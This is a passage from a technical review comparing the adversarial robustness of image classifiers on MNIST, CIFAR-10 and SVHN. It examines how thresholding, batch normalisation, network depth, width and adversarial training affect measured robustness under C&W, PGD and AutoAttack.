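MNIST images are nearly binary, unlike those in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Schmidt and colleagues model them with images whose pixels are all −1 or +1. Each class has a typical pattern, and each image is a copy of its class's pattern with some pixels flipped at random.

A linear classifier still needs many training images to be robust here, but a non-linear one can first round every pixel to −1 or +1. If no pixel has changed by as much as 1, rounding restores the original image exactly. A classifier learned from one image is then both accurate and robust.

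For real MNIST images, they replaced a network's first convolutional layer with two fixed filters,

$$\max(0,\,x-\varepsilon)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,\,1-x-\varepsilon).$$

One filter removes differences among very dark pixels, and the other does the same for very bright ones. With ε = 0.1 and otherwise ordinary training, the network came close to the best known accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 0.1. Adding the filters to adversarial training also greatly reduced the number of images it needed. On CIFAR-10, the filters made no significant difference.

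This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because it changes one component and the benefit appears only on the dataset where it is expected. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that many successful MNIST defences work by thresholding, whether or not their designers intended it.

It explains L∞ robustness much better than it explains the C&W distances, because an L2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Brightening seven black pixels to mid-grey gives an L2 distance of √(7 × 0.25), or about 1.3, which is less than the mean best-case change on MNIST. Each of those pixels moves well past a threshold of 0.1. This fits the earlier result for an MNIST network with L∞ adversarial training, which had almost no accuracy left at an L2 distance of 2 under a region search attack.

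Near-binary pixels could still raise the L2 distance somewhat, but they raised it by only about 41% in the earlier linear example, compared with a factor of 6 to 8 in the original results. Frozen black pixels can inflate the measured distance further when the attack runs for too few steps, but Carlini and Wagner ran it long enough to avoid this.

The remaining difference may come from the patterns that the networks learn. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* distinguishes robust features, which still predict the class after a small attack, from non-robust ones, which predict it on clean images but can be reversed by a small change. Faint textures that predict the class may be more common in photographs than in pen strokes. Ordinary training would use them because they improve accuracy, but they wouldn't show up in the class averages or the distances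 between images. This would explain why the order is reversed on linear models, which can't detect most textures, but it is a hypothesis that none of the measurements above tests across the three datasets.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers usually compare the datasets at different perturbation limits, which hides most of the gap between them. The usual L∞ limits are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so an attack on MNIST can change each pixel by almost ten times as much.

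Wang, Zhou and colleagues used these limits for PGD in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They also ran the C&W L2 attack on networks adversarially trained with TRADES, AT-AWP (which also perturbs the network's weights during training) and MAIL-TRADES (which counts some images more heavily than others). The undefended networks in the table are a LeNet-5 for MNIST and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

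| Training and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 99.20% | 92.24% | 96.09% |
| Undefended, PGD | 0.67% | 5.27% | 8.84% |
| TRADES, C&W | 97.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| AT-AWP, C&W | 95.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MAIL-TRADES, C&W | 51.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The undefended MNIST network looks the weakest of the three under PGD only because its attacker had the largest limit. The small difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN may not mean much either. BIM left the SVHN network with 5.67% accuracy at the same limit, so PGD had missed some adversarial examples.

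The much higher C&W accuracy on MNIST is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe the attack as L2-bounded but give no L2 limit. Without one, the 97.4% accuracy on MNIST measures how often the search failed, and the 0.4% doesn't show how much the successful attacks changed the images. The learning rate also differed, at 0.01 on MNIST and 0.0005 on the other datasets. All runs used 1,000 iterations and nine search steps over c, starting from 0.001.

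At those MNIST settings, the learning rate and number of iterations are large enough for the attack to brighten black pixels, so something else probably stopped the search. One possible cause is thresholding. If adversarial training made the networks insensitive to slight brightening of the background, the gradients there would be near zero and would not indicate which pixels to change.

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, compare all three datasets under FGSM, PGD and random noise, but not C&W. They fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers, then attacked them with perturbation limits from 0.001 to 0.5. ResNet-50's lowest accuracy under PGD was 23.2% on CIFAR-10, 31.9% on MNIST and 34.2% on SVHN.

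If pixels run from 0 to 1, those figures can't be accurate measures of robustness. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, about 11% on MNIST and about 20% on SVHN. Random noise also reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 7.3%, while PGD reduced it only to 31.9%. Either the attacks were too weak or they used a different pixel scale, and the results don't support a ranking of the datasets.

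### Why MNIST results alone are not enough

Carlini and Wagner based their warning about MNIST on tests of ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Several that seemed to work on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10.

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a detector that looks for unusual principal components, the main directions in which the training images vary. It separated clean MNIST images from C&W examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, where clean pixels are almost always exactly black and the attack makes them very slightly grey. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on that dataset. An attacker who knows about the detector can leave the border pixels unchanged.

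Another detector, from Feinman and colleagues, estimates how typical an image is of its predicted class from the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. On MNIST, evading it raised the mean C&W distance from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the attack didn't need to evade it, because in 80% of cases the detector rated the adversarial image as more typical than the original.

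A defence can have a larger relative effect on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The most effective of the ten methods randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether its predictions remain stable. Evading it raised the mean distance from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Even then, the CIFAR-10 changes were too faint to see, while those on MNIST were close to visible.

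Carlini and Wagner recommend testing defences on more than MNIST. They found that defences that had been tested only on MNIST typically couldn't produce an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, failed there even against FGSM, or were weaker there than the other defences.

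## Why do linear, LeNet and ResNet classifiers differ?

On CIFAR-10, ordinarily trained ResNets tend to be more accurate than smaller convolutional networks on clean images, but easier to fool at a fixed L2 distance. Goibert and Dohmatob set no distance limit for the C&W attack, so their accuracies (0.0% for a LeNet, 1.5% for a ResNet-18) measure only how often the attack's search failed and don't show this difference. Depth, batch normalisation and training settings all seem to contribute, and no experiment has fully separated their effects. Whether a network is trained ordinarily or adversarially matters much more than any of these.

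### Margins and gradients

For a linear classifier, the distance to a boundary is exactly the logit gap divided by the norm of the weight difference. A network has no fixed weight difference, but close to an image the gradient of the logit margin plays the same role. If m(x) is the margin, then for a small change δ

$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+\nabla m(x)\cdot\delta.$$

The margin falls fastest when δ points directly against the gradient, so it reaches zero at a distance of about

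$$D(x)\approx\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}.$$

As in the linear case, another wrong class may be closer than the runner-up, so a careful estimate requires repeating the calculation for every wrong class and keeping the smallest result.

An image with a large margin can therefore still be easy to attack. Suppose an image has a margin of 5 and a gradient norm of 10 on a LeNet, and a margin of 15 and a gradient norm of 75 on a ResNet. The estimated distance to the boundary is 0.5 for the LeNet but only 0.2 for the ResNet, even though the ResNet's margin is three times as large.

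The gradient can be larger in a deeper network because, by the chain rule, it is a product with one factor per layer. Its norm can't exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms. A residual block computes F(x) + x, so if F amplifies changes by at most 0.5, the whole block amplifies them by at most 1.5, and eight such blocks by at most 1.5⁸, or about 26. The actual gradient may be far smaller. The same layers also amplify the real differences between classes, which increases the margin, so depth makes a network easier to fool only if it amplifies the adversarial direction more than those differences.

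The ratio also explains how Szegedy and colleagues' best linear MNIST model could make far more errors than their small networks without being much easier to fool. Its margins and gradients may both be small.

### Where the approximation fails

The gradient describes the network only near the image. A ReLU network is exactly linear until one of its units switches on or off, and then the slope changes. The boundary is closer than the formula predicts if the margin falls more steeply further out, and farther away if the slope levels off.

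The formula is least useful when the network doesn't respond to small changes. Suppose the margin is 2 − 8 · max(0, p − 0.3), where p is the brightness of a pixel that starts at black. The gradient at p = 0 is zero, so the formula gives an infinite distance, but the margin reaches zero at p = 0.55. Mądry and colleagues found something similar in their adversarially trained MNIST network, whose first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at an L2 distance of 4.5, but an attack that used only the predicted labels fooled the network much more easily.

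A conservative version of the formula uses the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood. Suppose that, everywhere within distance m/G of the image, the gap between the correct logit and each wrong one has a gradient norm of at most G. Then no adversarial example is closer than m/G. G is hard to find because sampling nearby points can miss the steepest gradient.

Most ResNets use batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network using their mean and spread over each batch of training images. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) measured how quickly the loss gradient changes direction. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradient after adding slight Gaussian noise, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. Batch normalisation lowered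 this similarity.

Their attacks show how misleading a single gradient can be. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean | FGSM, L∞ 4/255 | PGD, L2 0.25 | PGD with C&W loss, L2 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | no | 90.1% | 32.5% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| VGG11 | yes | 92.5% | 40.9% | 39.3% | 39.0% |
| VGG16 | no | 91.9% | 23.3% | 34.0% | 34.4% |
| VGG16 | yes | 93.7% | 51.3% | 28.6% | 24.0% |
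| ResNet-50 | no | 92.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 17.1% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 95.6% | 38.1% | 9.2% | 8.7% |

Under FGSM, which uses only the first gradient, every network with batch normalisation looks more robust than its counterpart without it. Under PGD, which recalculates the gradient at each step, every network with batch normalisation looks less robust. The different norms aren't the reason, because PGD gave the same order with an L∞ limit of 1/255 as with the L2 limit.

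### A WideResNet against a LeNet

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared LeNet-5 with WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network with ten times the usual number of filters. They used three datasets in MNIST's format: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST with more test digits). They attacked both networks with 100-step PGD under an L∞ limit. Each cell gives the WideResNet's accuracy, then the LeNet's, in percent.

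| ε | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | QMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6 / 90.5 | 98.6 / 95.5 | 99.5 / 98.9 |
| 1/255 | 77.6 / 84.0 | 98.5 / 94.9 | 99.4 / 98.8 |
| 4/255 | 13.5 / 55.7 | 97.6 / 92.4 | 99.0 / 98.0 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 / 26.9 | 95.0 / 87.3 | 98.3 / 96.4 |
| 12/255 | 0.0 / 9.0 | 84.2 / 80.2 | 96.7 / 93.4 |
| 20/255 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 30.7 / 57.6 | 75.9 / 79.7 |
| 32/255 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 17.6 | 1.7 / 35.5 |

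The WideResNet is more accurate on clean images from all three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST it is already behind at 1/255, and at 4/255 it trails by 42 points. On the other two datasets it leads up to 12/255 and trails at 20/255.

Because the curves cross, a ranking at one ε is misleading. On QMNIST, the WideResNet leads by 3 points at 12/255, but the LeNet leads by 34 at 32/255. The curves cross because the WideResNet's distances are more tightly bunched. The attack fools it on few digits within 12/255 but on nearly all of them within 32/255, whereas the LeNet misclassifies more digits at small ε but still gets over a third right at 32/255. Better clean accuracy explains only part of the WideResNet's early lead, since it lost about 3 points between 0 and 12/255 while the LeNet lost more than 5.

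These results don't come from C&W attacks, and the classifiers could rank differently under L2 attacks. The WideResNets were also trained for 20 epochs and the LeNets for 50. But both networks' accuracy fell below 1% on every dataset at 55/255, so the attack can't have had serious trouble finding adversarial examples.

The study focuses on kernel machines, which score an image by its similarity to each training image. One of them reached 90.26% clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, almost the same as the LeNet, and kept 81.19% under attack at 4/255. Yadav and colleagues also tested a kernel machine that learns which combinations of pixels matter most. On SVHN, learning these combinations raised clean accuracy from 62.56% to 82.46% but lowered accuracy at 4/255 from 46.01% to 36.08%. Better clean accuracy can therefore come with worse accuracy under attack even in classifiers that aren't deep networks.

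### Is fragility the price of accuracy?

An older comparison covers many more architectures, though on ImageNet. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, ran the C&W attack on 18 classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), with a search over c and random target classes. The attack succeeded nearly every time, so they could compare distances. Among the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the L2 distance divided by the number of pixels was roughly

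$$\big[1.1\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})+2.1\big]\times10^{-5}.$$

By this formula, AlexNet's distance is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and halving a network's error rate reduces the distance by about 0.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The formula is fitted to only six networks. A less accurate network isn't necessarily more robust. One of the small MobileNets was only 59.1% accurate and was still among the easiest to fool. Networks from the same family had similar distances despite their different sizes, and Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly harder to fool in L∞.

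Dividing by the number of pixels exaggerates the L2 trend. NASNet takes images of 331 × 331 pixels and AlexNet about 227 × 227, so the same L2 change comes out about half as large for NASNet. The L∞ distances don't have this problem and show the same trend, so the trade-off isn't entirely an artefact. Batch normalisation is another possible confounder, since AlexNet and the VGG design predate it and most of the later architectures use it.

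Clean accuracy doesn't determine robustness on its own. In Benz and colleagues' ImageNet results, VGG16 and ResNet-50 without batch normalisation had almost the same clean accuracy, at 71.59% and 71.60%. PGD at an L2 distance of 0.25 reduced the VGG16's accuracy to 15.55% and the ResNet-50's to 28.00%.

On CIFAR-10, the order was reversed. Without batch normalisation, the VGG16 had a clean accuracy of 91.9% and the ResNet-50 had 92.2%, but the stronger attack on each reduced these to 34.0% and 17.1%. The ResNet did worse on only one of the two datasets, which suggests that residual networks are not inherently fragile. The training settings may partly explain this, since the initial learning rate on CIFAR-10 was ten times higher for the ResNet than for the VGG.

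### Depth, width and shortcuts

VGG networks have no shortcuts, so comparing VGG networks of different depths leaves out the effect of shortcuts. In the CIFAR-10 table above, going from VGG11 to VGG16 without batch normalisation lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points at an L2 distance of 0.25. But the same change made almost no difference on SVHN, where Benz and colleagues measured 63.9% for VGG11 and 62.2% for VGG16.

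Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues tested more depths on CIFAR-10 in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). They used PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.03 on standardised pixels, or about 2/255 on the usual scale. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| VGG layers | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.3% / 55.6% | 90.5% / 40.6% |
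| 11 | 90.4% / 53.7% | 91.2% / 43.8% |
| 13 | 91.7% / 40.3% | 93.0% / 28.5% |
| 16 | training failed | 92.8% / 28.9% |
| 19 | training failed | 92.7% / 30.0% |

Nearly all of the loss in robustness comes between 11 and 13 layers, and going from 13 to 19 makes no real difference. VGG13 adds its two extra layers near the input, whereas VGG16 and VGG19 add theirs later, so the position of a layer may matter more than the total number. In the networks with batch normalisation, clean accuracy also rises most between 11 and 13 layers, so it's hard to tell whether the loss of robustness comes from the extra layers or from the features that improve accuracy.

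Depth can also help. In fully connected MNIST networks without batch normalisation, Galloway and colleagues found that deeper networks were more robust.

There is less evidence about the effect of shortcuts. In the same study, a WideResNet-28-10 had only 8 to 9% accuracy at an L2 distance of about 0.4 on CIFAR-10, while an eight-layer VGG had 60 to 66%. But the WideResNet was also deeper, wider and about 7 points more accurate on clean images. Galloway and colleagues leave the role of shortcuts to future work.

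Benz and colleagues removed the shortcuts from ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 and found that the gradient similarity was nearly the same by the end of training. Changing the width or depth also had only small effects on it. These choices could still affect robustness, because the similarity measures only how much the gradient changes direction, not its size or the margin, both of which affect the distance.

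### Batch normalisation

At test time, batch normalisation multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, which one could build into the weights of the neighbouring layer. A network without it can therefore represent the same classifier, so any effect on robustness must come from what the network learns during training.

Galloway and colleagues ran the clearest test of batch normalisation on MNIST, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers. Adding it to one layer barely changed clean accuracy (97.95% without, 97.88% with), but reduced accuracy under a 100-step L∞ attack from 66.7% to 22.9%.

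Adding batch normalisation also lowered adversarial accuracy in the L2 results, though the size of the drop varied. On SVHN, an eight-layer VGG's adversarial accuracy fell from 22.0% to 1.6% at a distance of about 0.8, while its clean accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.5%. On CIFAR-10, at about half that distance, the same design's adversarial accuracy fell from 65.6% to 59.7%. The WideResNet's fell only from 9.4% to 8.3%, but the version "without" batch normalisation still had one such layer, and its adversarial accuracy was already low.

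Batch normalisation has a less consistent effect when networks are matched by clean accuracy. In the depth table, the eight-layer VGG with batch normalisation and the 11-layer one without it are almost equally accurate on clean images, but the eight-layer network is 13 points worse under attack. However, the 11-layer network with batch normalisation does slightly better under attack than the 13-layer one without it, which has similar clean accuracy. Some of the apparent loss of robustness from batch normalisation may therefore come from higher clean accuracy, however the network achieves it.

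A weak attack can also inflate the measured effect of batch normalisation. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, batch normalisation lowers adversarial accuracy by 20 points under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but by only 8 with the C&W loss. The cross-entropy attack had missed many adversarial examples on the network without batch normalisation.

Benz and colleagues think that batch normalisation helps networks learn the non-robust features discussed earlier. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which only such features matched the labels. The network began to learn after about 25 epochs with batch normalisation, but never did better than guessing without it. Three other normalisation methods also made networks easier to fool, so the use of batches is probably not the main cause.

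Training settings can matter as much as the architecture. On MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, weight decay raised the fully connected network's accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9% without batch normalisation and from 8.6% to 66.2% with it. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.0 points respectively. If a LeNet and a ResNet are trained with different weight decay, a difference in their accuracy under attack may therefore come from the weight decay rather than the architecture.

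### Capacity under adversarial training

An adversarially trained network must correctly label every point near each training image, which can require a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues tested whether larger networks do this better. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version that had ten times as many filters in most layers, using PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

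| Training | Clean, narrow | Clean, wide | PGD, narrow | PGD, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 95.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Extra width helped under both kinds of training, but it helped the undefended network very little. With adversarial training, it mostly improved clean accuracy. The adversarial training loss fell from 1.11 to 0.02, but accuracy on attacked test images rose by only two points. Schmidt and colleagues found the same overfitting on CIFAR-10.

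Too little capacity can make adversarial training fail completely. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network of two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label.

Later studies agree that greater capacity can improve robustness but disagree about how reliably. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that larger WideResNets were more robust on CIFAR-10, and that deeper ones could be more robust than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found no substantial correlation between robustness and total depth or width, and large differences in robustness between networks with the same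 computational requirements.

Where the extra capacity is added may explain some of this disagreement. Residual networks for CIFAR-10 usually have three stages, each at a lower resolution than the one before. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that narrowing the last stage could improve robustness, while narrowing either of the first two reduced it. Two networks of the same total size can therefore differ considerably in robustness, and adding filters to every stage puts some where they may reduce it.

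A larger network doesn't necessarily generalise worse, either. *Concave Certificates* (2026) trained convolutional networks adversarially on only 1,000 MNIST images, and the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with depth or width. The gap alone doesn't show which network was the most robust.

### The best defended classifiers

Residual networks can be among the easiest classifiers to fool or among the hardest, depending on how they are trained. By 2023, an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 had the best L2 result on CIFAR-10, with about 85% accuracy at a distance of 0.5 and about 95% on clean images. Its training included 50 million synthetic images. Newer networks may have improved on this result. By comparison, Benz and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 kept only about 9% accuracy at a distance of 0.25.

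L∞ results have also improved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 entry at an L∞ limit of 8/255 had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images, compared with 45.8% and 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' wide network. The leading entry is a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, so the 28-point gain under attack reflects more data and better training as well as a larger network.

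The second entry adds an operation to the same network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have ranked it first, but an attack adapted to the added operation reduced this to 73.10%.

MNIST and SVHN have no comparable L2 leaderboard. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports 94.94% accuracy on MNIST under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network at a relative L2 distance of 0.075. If that means 7.5% of the image's norm, it is about 0.7 for a typical digit, half the median distance at which the C&W attack fooled Rony's undefended MNIST network. The result is good, but an undefended network might also have kept much of its accuracy at such a short distance.
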